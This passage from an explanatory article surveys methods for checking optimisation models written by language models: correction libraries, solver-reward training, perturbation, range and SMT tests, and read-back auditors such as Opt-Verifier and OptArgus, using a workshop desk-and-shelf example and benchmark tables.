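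A model can also receive the right hint and not follow it. In a transport problem with more supply than demand, GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint to allow deliveries through intermediate points but not the one about surplus stock, and its answer was still wrong.

### A library of past corrections

AlphaOPT, by Kong and colleagues, stores advice in a library that grows as the system makes mistakes. Each entry has a label, a condition describing when the advice applies, an explanation, and an example with a wrong and a correct version.

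The system learns from problems whose optimal value is known. If GPT-4o's program gives a different value, the model keeps revising it and running the solver until the values match. It then compares the failed formulation with the successful program and writes an entry about the difference. Before adding the entry to the library, the system checks that searching for the original problem retrieves the entry and that using it corrects the original mistake.

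An entry based on one problem often has a condition that is too narrow or too broad. The system therefore sorts the problems connected with the entry into those it helped, those it misled and those where it would have helped but the search didn't find it. GPT-4o proposes several new wordings of the condition, and the system scores each one by

$$p = \frac{\text{helped problems kept} + \text{misled problems now excluded} + \text{missed problems now found}}{\text{all connected problems}}.$$

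Suppose an entry helped with six problems, misled the model on two and was missing from two others. Its original condition scores 6/10. A new wording that still covers the first six, excludes one of the two that went wrong and covers one of the two that were missed scores 8/10, so it replaces the original.

Kong and colleagues tested the library on 196 problems from the four collections they had trained on and 495 from two others.

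| GPT-4o with | Familiar collections | New collections |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 57.7% | 67.9% |
| AlphaOPT | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| AlphaOPT without revised conditions | 73.3% | 84.1% |
| AlphaOPT without any conditions | 76.5% | 83.6% |
| AlphaOPT without examples | 76.0% | 82.9% |

On the familiar collections, keeping the first version of each condition gave worse results than using no conditions. A condition written after a single failure can apparently do more harm than good until it has been tested on other problems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would start with a higher score and probably gain less.

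The library's entries show what the model found difficult. Two thirds of the entries on general formulation are about defining variables, including their domains and bounds. Another 16.7% are about writing constraints, for example mistakenly turning "at least" into an equation, and 11.9% are about units and scale. Among the entries on particular types of problem, the largest groups are resource allocation (38.9%) and network flow (31.9%), where balance is often the issue. These figures count lessons, so they don't show how often each mistake occurred.

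Kong and colleagues looked at the library entries that the system retrieved for problems GPT-4o could not solve without the library. About half of the entries helped to solve a problem, and a small share introduced a new error. Entries on the link between opening a facility and using it did worst, failing 70% of the time. The link is correct, but GPT-4o also added it to problems where there was nothing to open.

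*Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process* (Roy, 2025) describes a simpler library of 500 solved problems, all written by a language model. For each new request, the program finds the solved problems with the most similar wording and shows them to the translator. Qwen 3 30B's accuracy rose from 40% to 72% on one collection and from 32% to 56% on another.

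Roy assumes that problems with similar descriptions have similar mathematics. The matching requests about desks and paint would be an exception. When Kong and colleagues selected entries in AlphaOPT by similarity of wording, accuracy on the familiar collections fell by 4.9 percentage points. Roy checked that the 500 programs compile and run but had no expert confirm that they are right, so a condition missing from one could spread to new models.

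### Why solver feedback is a weak teacher

Hints and libraries leave the language model unchanged. Developers can also train the model to write better formulations. The solver seems a convenient source of feedback because it can run thousands of programs without human help, but what the model learns depends on which outputs are rewarded.

Take the simplest reward, one point for a program that runs and returns "optimal". Zhang and colleagues train with a method called GRPO, which has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the weight

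$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. In MathProg, the workshop program with 150 labour hours returns "optimal" with or without non-negativity. If the whole group runs successfully, every $r_i - \bar{r}$ is zero, and the model learns nothing about the missing condition. It can learn to avoid crashes, and to avoid the omissions that make a problem unbounded.

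Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the program's objective value $\hat{z}$ with a reference value $z^*$. An answer earns its point only if

$$\frac{|\hat{z} - z^*|}{|z^*| + 1} \leq 10^{-6}.$$

The faulty workshop program now fails at 150 hours but still earns the point at 100, where its answer is correct. So a model can learn a condition from this reward only through problems in which the condition is binding. Because the training uses gurobipy, where variables are non-negative by default, leaving out non-negativity never loses a point. A model trained this way could learn to rely on that default and then make errors, without any warning, in a tool that lets variables be negative unless told otherwise.

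AlphaOPT has the same weakness, since it accepts any program that reaches the known value. Kong and colleagues checked those programs and found three (0.8%) that had matched the value with an imprecise variable type. They suggest testing a program on several sets of figures, which would make more conditions binding, but leave this to later work. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 outputs from their trained model that had matching values and found them all correct, so a matching value seems to be a fairly good sign of correctness on their problems.

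### Training on cleaned data

A wrong reference answer is worse than a missing one. If the reference answer to the golf course problem were 28.57 carts, a model that correctly required whole numbers would return 29 and receive no reward, and training would teach it to drop the condition.

Before training, Zhang and colleagues therefore cleaned their data. In one set of 2,700 problems, they found 180 that lacked necessary information. A language model supplied the missing figures, and experts checked them. The researchers then had the larger GPT-OSS-120B solve every problem 64 times with the experts' hints and took the most common result as the new reference answer. The new answer differed from the original for 602 problems. For a second set, they generated new problems from the 53 types.

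The method takes the numbers that a model invented in its own solution and writes them into the question. This works here because nobody will carry out the plans. A translator that did the same with a manager's request would be making assumptions without telling the manager.

Training GPT-OSS-20B to imitate solutions from the cleaned data raised its average on the three collections from 68.2% to 81.7%, while training it on the original data lowered the average to 57.9%. The two training sets differ in several ways, including which model wrote the solutions, so correcting wrong answers explains only part of the gap.

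In a second version, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B with the reward described above. The model could run and revise its program over three rounds, and its score was the average across them. This version doesn't build on the one that learned by imitation.

| GPT-OSS-20B | IndustryOR | Mamo-Complex | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first draft | 66.2% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Trained by imitation, first draft | 69.0% | 85.8% | 73.0% |
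| Trained with rewards, first draft | 72.0% | 85.4% | 75.7% |
| Trained with rewards, first draft with expert hints | 75.8% | 90.0% | 85.2% |
| The same after five rounds | 78.5% | 92.3% | 91.0% |

Averaging the reward over the rounds matters for the first draft. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the last round, first drafts on IndustryOR were correct 64.7% of the time, slightly less often than before training. After five rounds, however, the result was better than with the averaged reward (79.8% against 75.9%, both without hints). Rewarding only the last round gives the model no incentive to get the conditions right at the start, which is a disadvantage if a manager uses the first answer.

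Training by imitation also made the model lose its ability to call other software tools correctly. Its score fell from 64.8% to zero, while the version trained with rewards kept the ability. An assistant that has to look up last month's routes before asking about them would need it.

The trained model can learn more from a run than the reward measures, because it also receives the solver's messages and the printed plan. In one problem, a timber company buys wood at 410 and can sell it in the same quarter at 425. The model's first program charged 70 for storage even on wood sold at once, which turned a gain of 15 into a loss of 55, so the solver's best plan was to do nothing. No error message appeared, but the model treated a profit of zero as a sign of a possible error and corrected the storage cost. The faulty workshop program gives a plausible profit of 1,900, so the model would have to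 print and check the number of desks to find the mistake.

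## Testing a model with the solver

A benchmark can compare a program's result with a reference answer. The workshop manager has no reference answer, but can use the solver to quickly rerun the model with a different figure, an extra condition or another objective. If the model responds in a way that the real workshop couldn't, something in the model is wrong.

### What solver messages reveal

The solver's status message is a quick check on the model. "Unbounded" usually means that a limit is missing, and many solvers can also report a ray, a direction in which the objective improves without end. In the workshop example, when a shelf earns 15 and the model omits non-negativity, the ray adds one desk and removes one shelf at each step. A real workshop can't make fewer than zero shelves, so the ray shows that the model needs a lower bound on shelves.

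"Infeasible" suggests that the model has a condition too many or a condition that is too strict, unless the request really is impossible. Suppose a customer orders 50 desks and the workshop still has 40 machine hours and 150 labour hours. The correct model has no solution. To find the cause, a solver can extract the small set of contradictory conditions mentioned earlier, which *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) calls an irreducible infeasible subset. Here the set is

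$$d \geq 50, \qquad d + s \leq 40, \qquad s \geq 0.$$

The labour limit isn't in the set, because 50 desks need only 50 labour hours. Removing any one of the three conditions makes the model solvable, but the set doesn't show which one should change. The manager would probably turn down part of the order or find more machine time. A program told only to make the model solvable might delete $s \geq 0$, and the solver would then return 50 desks, −10 shelves and a profit of 600, with the status "optimal". A translator that left out non-negativity from the start would get the same plan, so the omission can also keep the manager from being warned that the order needs more machine time than is available.

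The 2023 paper presents a chatbot that explains such conflicts in ordinary language, and *OptiChat* (2025) develops it for practitioners without an optimisation expert at hand. Such explanations are available only after the solver reports a conflict. Yet according to *OptiLoop* (2026), most systems that translate requests still check mainly whether the program runs and whether the solver finds a feasible solution.

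### How ReLoop works

Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, present a system that looks for errors which produce no message. It begins with a prompt in four stages:

1. The language model identifies the objective, the decisions, the constraints and the given figures.
2. It writes the mathematical model, with a domain for every variable.
3. It writes the code.
4. It compares the code with the request, looking for missing constraints, missing costs or revenues, and wrong numbers.

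At the second stage, the language model must decide whether each variable is continuous, integer or binary, and give its reason. The prompt tells it to look for quantities, such as trucks, that make no sense as fractions, but gives no similar advice about whether a variable can be negative. ReLoop's code uses gurobipy, which sets lower bounds to zero by default, and this usually makes up for the missing advice.

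The program then runs the code. If the code crashes, or the solver reports an infeasible or unbounded problem, the language model receives the error and writes a new version, up to three times. For an infeasible problem, the error message includes the conflicting constraints.

Code that runs goes on to the perturbation tests. The language model reads the request again and lists up to ten constraints and up to ten costs or revenues that the formal model should contain, along with the figure that belongs to each. ReLoop changes one figure at a time and solves the model again:

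| Figure | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.001 |
| Demand | 100 |
| Cost | 0.001 |
| Revenue | 100 |
| Anything else | 0.01 |

The idea is that a drastic change should matter if the formal model uses the figure. ReLoop measures the effect by comparing the new objective value $z'$ with the original value $z^*$:

$$r = \frac{|z' - z^*|}{|z^*|}.$$

If $r$ is below 5%, ReLoop flags the constraint or term as probably missing and triggers a repair. If $r$ is between 5% and 30%, it records the result as uncertain and leaves the code unchanged. At 30% or above, it treats the constraint or term as present. It also treats a constraint as present if the change makes the problem infeasible, as multiplying demand by 100 often does.

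The language model receives the request, the code and the suspected omissions, and has up to three attempts at a repair. ReLoop restores the earlier code if the new version crashes or changes the objective value by more than 4%.

The rollback protects a correct program from a false alarm, but it can also undo a correct repair. If a missing limit makes the profit 10% too high, restoring the limit lowers the reported profit by about 9%, so ReLoop undoes the repair. Under the published rule, ReLoop can keep a repair only if the missing part hardly affects the current objective value.

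### What ReLoop achieved

Lian and colleagues also built a benchmark, RetailOpt-190, from 38 retail scenarios, each with five sets of figures. In the basic scenario, a retailer plans orders for three perishable products at five distribution centres over 20 periods. Other scenarios add complications such as minimum orders, returns or a failed supplier.

The descriptions deliberately leave boundary conditions implicit, including that the retailer has no older stock in the first period. Without this condition, the solver can start with older goods that nobody paid for, and the total cost comes out near zero. In another group of scenarios, demand far exceeds supply, but the retailer is allowed to lose sales at a penalty. If the translator makes demand a hard constraint, the resulting model is infeasible, so here the solver's status message does reveal the mistake.

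The table shows how often the solver returned a feasible solution ("ran") and how often the objective value was right, which on most retail problems means within 0.01% of the reference answer. Each row adds one part of ReLoop. The last two columns come from MAMO-ComplexLP, a collection of 203 shorter problems.

| | Claude Opus 4.6, retail: ran | Right | DeepSeek-V3.2, retail: ran | Right | Claude, MAMO: right | DeepSeek, MAMO: right |
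|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.1% | 22.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| Four-stage prompt | 93.7% | 31.1% | 53.2% | 3.7% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| With error messages | 99.5% | 31.1% | 97.4% | 5.8% | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| With perturbation tests | 100.0% | 31.1% | 97.4% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 62.6% |

With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a feasible solution for 91.1% of the 190 retail problems but the right value for only one. A feasible solution was therefore almost no evidence that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written a correct model.

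On the retail problems, the four-stage prompt raised Claude's share of right answers from 22.6% to 31.1%, correcting 20 wrong answers and spoiling 4 right ones. The later checks made every program run but didn't raise that share, so more than two thirds of Claude's final programs contained silent errors. Lian and colleagues attribute most of these errors to models that divide up the problem wrongly but whose results still change plausibly when a figure changes.

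The perturbation tests did better on MAMO-ComplexLP, where they raised Claude's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8% by fixing 11 wrong answers and breaking 2 correct ones. These problems are simpler, and their errors are more often a single missing constraint or cost. But the staged prompt hurt OptMATH-32B, which its developers had trained to go straight from a problem to code. Its accuracy on this collection fell from 56.2% to 30.0% with the four stages, and the full system raised it only to 31.0%.

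### What a changed figure can't reveal

A perturbation test can show that a figure influences the result, but not that the model uses it correctly. If the workshop model wrongly used two labour hours per shelf instead of three, cutting the available labour would still wipe out the profit, and ReLoop would report the labour limit as present. Lian and colleagues list wrong coefficients among the errors their method can't handle.

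The test also needs the constraint to contain a number it can change. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about making boats, planes, trains and trucks from wood and steel. The mathematical model required at least as many planes as boats, while the code required at least as many boats as planes. ReLoop accepted the program. The rule compares two variables and contains no capacity or cost that ReLoop could multiply. The best plan made only 89 trains, so both versions gave the reference answer of 623.

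Another weakness is that the same language model writes the code and lists what to test. If it left a condition out of the code, it may well leave it out of the list too.

False alarms occur when a condition is present but not binding. Suppose the correct workshop model, with 150 labour hours, also limits desk sales to 20 a week. The best plan includes no desks, so cutting that limit to 0.02 leaves the profit at 1,600. With $r = 0$, ReLoop would report the limit as missing even though the code contains it.

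Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, rebuilt ReLoop's test and applied it to 326 correct models. It raised an alarm on 54.9% of them. They tested only the alarms, not the rollback that would have prevented some of the harm. They also proved that changing the 5% threshold can't solve the problem, because every threshold above zero fails some correct models and a threshold of zero never raises an alarm.

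### The workshop without non-negativity

ReLoop's published rules are simple enough to apply to the workshop by hand, though Lian and colleagues did not test this example. The test here uses the faulty model with 150 labour hours and a profit of 1,900, and assumes that the code lets both variables go negative. As shown earlier, this model's profit is 10 times the machine hours plus 10 times the labour hours, so the effect of each cut is easy to calculate.

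| Change | Profit in the faulty model | $r$ | ReLoop's reading | Profit in the correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine hours from 40 to 0.04 | 1,500.4 | 21% | Uncertain, no repair | 1.6 |
| Labour hours from 150 to 0.15 | 401.5 | 79% | Present | 3 |
| Profit per desk from 20 to 2,000 | Unbounded | None | No rule given | 80,000 |
| Profit per shelf from 40 to 4,000 | Unbounded | None | No rule given | 160,000 |

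The two capacity tests correctly trigger no repair, because the model contains both limits. No test checks the sign condition, because the request contains no figure for it.

If something else led the language model to add the condition, the profit would fall from 1,900 to 1,600, a change of 15.8%, and ReLoop's rollback would restore the faulty version.

The same runs do contain evidence of the error, but $r$ doesn't capture it. With 0.04 machine hours a week (less than two and a half minutes), the workshop can make practically nothing, yet the faulty model still gives a profit of about 1,500, from roughly 75 shelves and −75 desks. ReLoop measures how far the profit moved, but the profit after the change is stronger evidence of the error.

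This suggests testing the model with no machine time, when the profit has to be zero. The faulty model gives a profit of 1,500 with 150 labour hours and 1,000 with 100, so the test exposes the error even in a week when the normal plan is correct. The test relies on knowing that every product needs the machines.

The two price tests can also reveal an error in the model. The workshop's hours are limited, so higher prices can't give it unlimited profit. Lian and colleagues have ReLoop skip a price test if the result is infeasible, but they give no rule for an unbounded result. Treating an unbounded result as a sign of error would catch the missing sign condition here, again with either number of labour hours.

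### Testing the direction of change

Li and Hai replace the threshold with facts that optimisation theory guarantees. They give each figure in the request a role, such as capacity, requirement, cost or amount used per unit. The role determines how a correct model's best result can change when the figure changes. For example, more capacity can't make the best result worse, and a higher requirement can't make it better. This kind of test allows the result to stay the same, so a slack limit passes.

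Some of their tests use extreme values, as the test with no machine time does. If a problem consists only of costs and requirements, setting every requirement to zero must bring the cost to zero. Another test makes an activity so expensive that the best plan should avoid it, then checks that the result matches that of a model in which the activity is forbidden.

None of the 326 correct models failed. The tests were weaker at finding omissions. Li and Hai created 846 faulty models by deleting a single constraint each time. They detected 42.9% of these when they had a trusted description of the full model for comparison, and none without it. A program that has lost a constraint behaves exactly like a correct program for a problem that never had it, so testing the program alone reveals no contradiction.

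Li and Hai assume that every variable is non-negative, so they don't look for a missing sign condition. But one of their direction tests happens to detect one in the workshop example. If each desk takes two machine hours instead of one, the profit shouldn't rise. With 150 labour hours, the faulty model's profit rises from 1,900 to 1,960, because each negative desk now frees two machine hours. With 100 labour hours, the profit falls from 1,400 to 1,360, as it might in a correct model, so the test doesn't detect the missing condition.

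The guarantee against false alarms also depends on correct roles. In practice, a language model assigns the roles, and on one collection the tests flagged 155 of 562 programs whose objective values were right. Li and Hai examined all 155 and found that 23.2% were faulty despite their correct values. In the other 76.8%, the alarm came from a mistake in the roles or labels, such as treating the hours needed per unit as a capacity. A more lenient version, which skips a test when the role doesn't match how the program uses the figure, reduced the false alarms to 13 but also missed more of the wrong programs.

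### Adding a condition and solving again

The simplest test for a suspected missing condition is to add it and solve again. Adding a condition can only leave the best result unchanged or make it worse, so any change shows that the model didn't already enforce it.

| Labour hours | Profit of the faulty model | With $d, s \geq 0$ added |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 700 | 600 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 150 | 1,900 | 1,600 |

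At 150 hours, the drop of 300 shows that the model omits the condition. At 100 hours nothing changes, which could mean that the model already contains the condition or that the condition isn't binding that week. Anyone running the test should therefore repeat it with figures from quiet and busy weeks.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues deleted constraints from optimisation models and kept the 2,619 cases in which the deletion provably changed the set of permitted solutions. Comparing the best objective values before and after the deletion didn't reveal the change in 53.5% of these cases. When they allowed fractions where the model had required whole numbers, the comparison missed 63.6% of the real changes. Adding a condition back involves the same comparison in reverse, so a single run with one set of figures could miss a similar share.

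A changed result doesn't show that the user wants the condition. In the earlier example, adding "at least one desk" also lowers the profit, though the manager didn't ask for or want that condition. The test shows that a condition affects the result, which can be a good reason to ask the user about it.

### Finding the range of each variable

A range test doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular condition. It sets the objective aside and asks the solver for the smallest and largest value that each variable can take. For desks, the first run is

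$$\min\; d \quad \text{subject to} \quad d + s \leq 40, \quad d + 3s \leq L.$$

Nothing here stops $d$ from falling forever, so the solver reports an unbounded problem whether $L$ is 100 or 150.

| Model | Desks | Shelves |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, 100 or 150 labour hours | $-\infty$ to $\infty$ | $-\infty$ to $\infty$ |
| Non-negative, 100 labour hours | 0 to 40 | 0 to 33⅓ |
| Non-negative, 150 labour hours | 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 |

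The range test works at 100 hours, even though adding the condition changed nothing there, because it covers every plan the model permits, not just the most profitable one. A manager can also judge the result without reading a formula, since "desks: any number, including negative ones" is obviously wrong.

The solver can also reveal unwanted bounds. If the translator wrote $d \geq 1$, the smallest number of desks would be 1. In the earlier overdraft example, the default bound would make the lowest January balance zero, although the firm's account can fall to −20,000. In the retail benchmark, the largest possible opening stock of older goods should be zero.

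Ranges are a less reliable test of whether a model requires whole numbers. The figure of 33⅓ shelves shows that the model permits fractions, but the range for desks would be 0 to 40 whether or not the model allowed fractions. To test desks, we can require $d$ to lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and check whether any solution remains. If one does, the model permits a fraction of a desk.

The closest published method is ORSMT, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. For each requirement, ORSMT searches for a solution that the model permits but the requirement forbids. If $\Phi$ stands for the model's conditions, $\psi$ for the requirement and $g$ for the circumstances in which it applies, the search is for a solution of

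$$\Phi \wedge g \wedge \neg\psi.$$

For the requirement that the number of desks be non-negative, $\psi$ is $d \geq 0$ and $g$ is always true. The faulty workshop model permits $d = -1$ and $s = 0$, which is a counterexample for either number of labour hours. If no counterexample exists, the model enforces the requirement, even if no single line of code expresses it. ORSMT uses a similar search to find redundant constraints. It removes one constraint and checks whether the others still rule out every solution that breaks it.

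One of the paper's cases shows why the requirements must come from the request, not the generated model. A language model had to choose tour packages at the lowest cost, within two capacity limits and two minimum quality levels. It left both quality levels out of the formulas and the code, so the solver's best plan was to run no tours at a cost of zero. Comparing the formulas with the code revealed a missing capacity limit, but adding it left the cost at zero. The cost changed to the correct answer, 16,300, only after the researchers restored the quality levels.

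ORSMT can check a requirement only after someone has written it as a formula. Similarly, *VeriSimpl* uses a solver to construct solutions on either side of each constraint in the model for a language model to judge, so it can't do this for a missing constraint. A range test doesn't need a list of requirements or constraints, though someone still has to recognise an absurd range.

It also takes two runs per variable, which is quick for desks and shelves but slow for a model with thousands of variables. Checking one variable of each kind first would find a bound that is missing from every variable of that kind. Exact searches also become harder as problems grow. With a limit of ten seconds, ORSMT finished comparing formulas and code for all 1,508 problems with one to four constraints, but for only 4 of the 14 with a thousand or more.

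Checking the range of each variable separately can't reveal a missing constraint between two variables. Suppose a warehouse can ship up to 500 units if it is open, and the translator omits the constraint that a closed warehouse ships nothing. Shipments range from 0 to 500 and the yes/no variable for opening ranges from 0 to 1, just as in the correct model. To find the error, we have to fix the warehouse as closed and maximise its shipments. The answer should be 0, but the faulty model gives 500.

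## Reading the model and its solution back against the request

A range test overlooks the missing constraint that only open warehouses can ship, but the error is easy to see in a plain description of the plan. In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a model with this fault on small invented figures and had a language model describe the result, in which warehouse 5 was closed but supplied 90 units to customer 4.

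A person or a language model can check for a missing rule by comparing the request with the formulas, the code or the solution. They only need to know, for example, that a closed warehouse can't ship anything, and nobody has to write that rule as a formula first.

### From formulas back to words

Opt-Verifier reads back both the formal model and its solution. It works in six steps:

1. A language model reads the request and names the type of problem, the variant and the detailed conditions, including unstated ones.
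2. It writes the formal model with this description at hand.
3. It translates the finished formulas back into a description of the same form.
4. It compares the two descriptions and comments on any difference.
5. After the solver has run, it describes the solution in ordinary words and looks for contradictions or absurdities.
6. It revises the formal model in line with the comments.

One of the paper's examples is a fishery that transports fish by sled dog or truck. A sled dog trip carries 100 fish and costs \$50, a truck trip carries 300 and costs \$100, and the budget is \$1,000. In step 1, the language model listed two unstated conditions, that the number of trips can't be negative and should be whole, and then wrote both into the formal model. Without non-negativity, the solver could keep swapping two sled dog trips for one truck trip, and the problem would be unbounded, as the workshop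 problem was when shelves earned only 15.

Liu and colleagues start with the problem type because GPT-4o-mini left out an essential rule when it modelled a request about canals directly, but gave the rule when they asked for the standard formulation of that type of problem. This resembles the car-wash question, where models often had the relevant fact but didn't use it.

### Water that disappears on the way

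The canal request describes nine reservoirs, numbered 0 to 8, with a maximum capacity $c_{ij}$ for the canal from reservoir $i$ to reservoir $j$. The task is to find how much water can travel from reservoir 0 to reservoir 8 in a day. A language model that reasoned step by step, but without Opt-Verifier, wrote

$$\max \sum_{j} x_{0j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \leq x_{ij} \leq c_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the amount of water sent from $i$ to $j$. This model omits balance, the rule that whatever enters an intermediate reservoir must leave it again:

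$$\sum_i x_{ik} = \sum_j x_{kj} \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, 7.$$

For example, with only two canals, one from reservoir 0 to reservoir 1 with a capacity of 10 and one from reservoir 1 to reservoir 8 with a capacity of 4, the right answer is 4. The faulty model returns 10 because none of its constraints requires the water to reach reservoir 8.

A reader can catch the missing conservation constraint by reading back either the model or its solution. The description of the request contains the phrase "maximum flow problem" and lists conservation of flow, while the description of the formulas lists only capacities. The solution sends 10 units into reservoir 1 and at most 4 out of it, which a reader can recognise as impossible.

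Reading back the model and reading back its solution don't always reveal the same errors. In the earlier workshop example, a description of the plan at 150 labour hours would include minus 15 desks. At 100 hours the plan is correct, so only comparing the formulas with the request can reveal the missing condition.

### What the two readings achieved

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for every step. The table shows the share of problems for which the model found the optimal solution.

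| | NL4Opt | Mamo-Complex | ComplexOR | IndustryOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 64.6% | 27.9% | 31.5% | 24.0% |
| Opt-Verifier | 96.5% | 66.7% | 78.9% | 45.0% |
| Without problem types and usual constraints | 91.8% | 54.2% | 63.1% | 34.0% |
| Without comparing the descriptions | 91.5% | 55.2% | 68.4% | 29.0% |
| Without reading the solution | 91.8% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 41.0% |

Across these four collections and a fifth, OptMATH, the average rose from 32.7% to 64.3%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that reasons at length, reached 58.1% without the method. Removing any one part lowered the score, and on IndustryOR the largest drop came from removing the comparison of descriptions. ComplexOR has only 19 problems, so two problems change its score by about ten points.

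Some of the improvement depends on how clean the test collections are. On a cleaned version of Mamo-Complex, the plain prompt already scored 57.7% and Opt-Verifier 78.3%, so the gain was about half as large. The method also left many errors on maximum-flow problems, the type that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate it. Accuracy on those in Mamo-Complex rose from 16% to 56%.

The checks help less when the translator already receives good advice. When Liu and colleagues added them to OptiMind, which provides hints for each problem type, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 6 percentage points on four collections. The checks account for about a seventh of the text that the language model processes, far less than writing and debugging the code.

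Liu and colleagues also tested the two checks separately. They took ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems from IndustryOR and prepared a correct model of each by hand. They made nine corrupted versions of every model by randomly deleting or rewriting variables and constraints, which gave 30 correct and 270 corrupted models. They reported that the structure comparison had a precision of 92% on easy problems, 89% on medium ones and 83% on hard ones, and that the reading of the solution had a precision of 93%, 91% and 86%.

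These figures are less impressive than they look. Nine in ten of the models were faulty, so a checker that rejected everything would score 90% on both the share of rejections that were justified and the share of verdicts that were right. Liu and colleagues also gave the structure comparison the correct model's structure to compare with, which wouldn't be available in use.

A further test used errors that language models had actually made. The structure comparison found 83% of errors in variables, 89% in objectives and 67% in constraints. Reading the solution found 95%, 94% and 79%, respectively. Both checks therefore missed constraint errors, which include omitted balance rules, most often. If the checks missed errors independently, only about 7% of constraint errors would get past both. But the same language model carries out both checks, so the true share is probably higher.

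### A catalogue of errors

Opt-Verifier compares a model with the usual form of its problem type. OptArgus, by Li and colleagues, instead looks for known kinds of error. Its catalogue has 83 types: 18 concern the objective, 18 the variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the step from formulas to code.

One group of three error types is called "missing implicit constraints". A model with one of these errors may include the objective, variables and stated constraints, but it omits rules that people in the field take for granted or that follow from what an action requires. A related variable error, "wrong sign domain", means that the model allows a variable to take signs it shouldn't or prevents it from taking signs it should.

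| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing default business rule | A flight crew ends its duty at an airport far from its base |
| Missing object that an action requires | An order is "loaded" although no loading bay does the work |
| Missing restriction to legal actions | A transport robot takes a shortcut where there is no track |
| Wrong sign domain, too loose | A warehouse ships a negative amount |
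| Wrong sign domain, too strict | A deviation from the plan can be positive but never negative |

The workshop's missing condition $d \geq 0$ belongs under "wrong sign domain", which the catalogue lists as a variable error. The last row covers unwanted constraints, like the default bound that kept the firm from using its overdraft. Other entries also describe unwanted conditions, such as a requirement that a continuous quantity be whole or a preference turned into a strict rule.

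### Specialist auditors

OptArgus receives the request, the formulas and the code. A coordinating language model first summarises the request, separates firm requirements from preferences, and decides which of four specialist auditors to call, one for each main category of error. The coordinator calls 1.9 auditors on average for correct models, and it can request a second opinion when a finding depends on another category. The auditor for code compares the code with the formulas, so it doesn't report a code error when the code faithfully copies a wrong formula.

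Each finding lists the suspicious element, the type of error and the evidence. Fixed rules then remove duplicates and put the most likely root cause first. If no findings remain, OptArgus reports nothing.

Much of the work is telling the auditors when not to object. For example, the prompt for the variable auditor says that "how many" alone doesn't prove that a quantity must be whole. The phrase counts as evidence if the request is about trips, bottles or boxes, but the auditor is warned not to infer whole numbers in blending problems. An auditor with these instructions should object to fractional desks but not to fractional litres of paint. When Li and colleagues removed this kind of detailed instruction from all four auditors, the share of planted errors that OptArgus identified exactly with its first finding fell from 40.3% to 22.8%.

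Li and colleagues built three test sets. The first contains 484 correct models from existing collections, and six experts cross-checked each one. For the second, they planted a single error in copies of these models, producing 1,266 cases that cover 58 of the 83 error types. The third contains 6,292 real outputs from 13 language models that each attempted the same 484 problems, and experts judged every output. For comparison, a single auditor received the same catalogue and did everything in one step. Both systems used DeepSeek-V3.2 for every role.

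| Test set | Measure | Single auditor | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 484 correct models | No finding | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,266 planted errors | Right main category named first | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| 1,266 planted errors | Exact type named first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| 1,266 planted errors | Findings per model | 2.15 | 1.22 |
| 6,292 real outputs | F1 for detecting a faulty model | 0.521 | 0.617 |

F1 combines missed errors and false alarms in one number:

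$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of faulty models that the auditor flags, $FP$ the number of correct models that it flags, and $FN$ the number of faulty ones that it misses. The experts found faults in 2,084 of the 6,292 real outputs, so an auditor that flagged everything would score about 0.50. The single auditor barely beats that, and OptArgus does so by a moderate margin.

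We can estimate how many errors OptArgus caught from its F1 score of 0.617 if we assume that its false-alarm rate on real outputs was 14.7%, the same as on the 484 correct models. It would then have flagged about 58% of the faulty outputs. Under the same assumption about its own false-alarm rate, the single auditor would have flagged about 72% of the faulty outputs and more than half of the correct ones.

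As the translator, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a fully correct model for 81% of the problems. At these rates, out of 100 of its models, OptArgus would catch about 11 of the 19 faulty ones and wrongly object to about 12 of the 81 correct ones. The single auditor would catch about 14 faulty models and wrongly object to 42 correct ones. As translators improve, a larger share of the objections will be wrong unless the auditors improve too.

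The earlier figure of 31.1% was the share of matching answers with hidden faults for one language model, ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained for optimisation. For the other 12 language models the share ranged from 1.0% to 24.5%, and for all 13 together it was 580 out of 4,788, or about 12%. Li and colleagues left out stronger models such as GPT-5.4 because those models made too few errors on these fairly easy problems. The experts who found the hidden faults could compare each answer with a certified correct model of the problem, which a reviewer of a new request wouldn't have.

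### Does the auditor share the author's blind spots?

An obvious objection to these auditors is that they could share the weakness of ReLoop's list of tests, whose author may forget the same condition twice. If a language model didn't think of the balance rule, its description of the request would omit it, as would the description of the formulas, and the two would match.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. In *SemOPT*, a language model reviewed and revised its own programs for IndustryOR over three rounds. The model corrected 66.7% of the errors that had caused a crash or an infeasible result, which gave it a message to work from, but only 21.4% of the silent errors.

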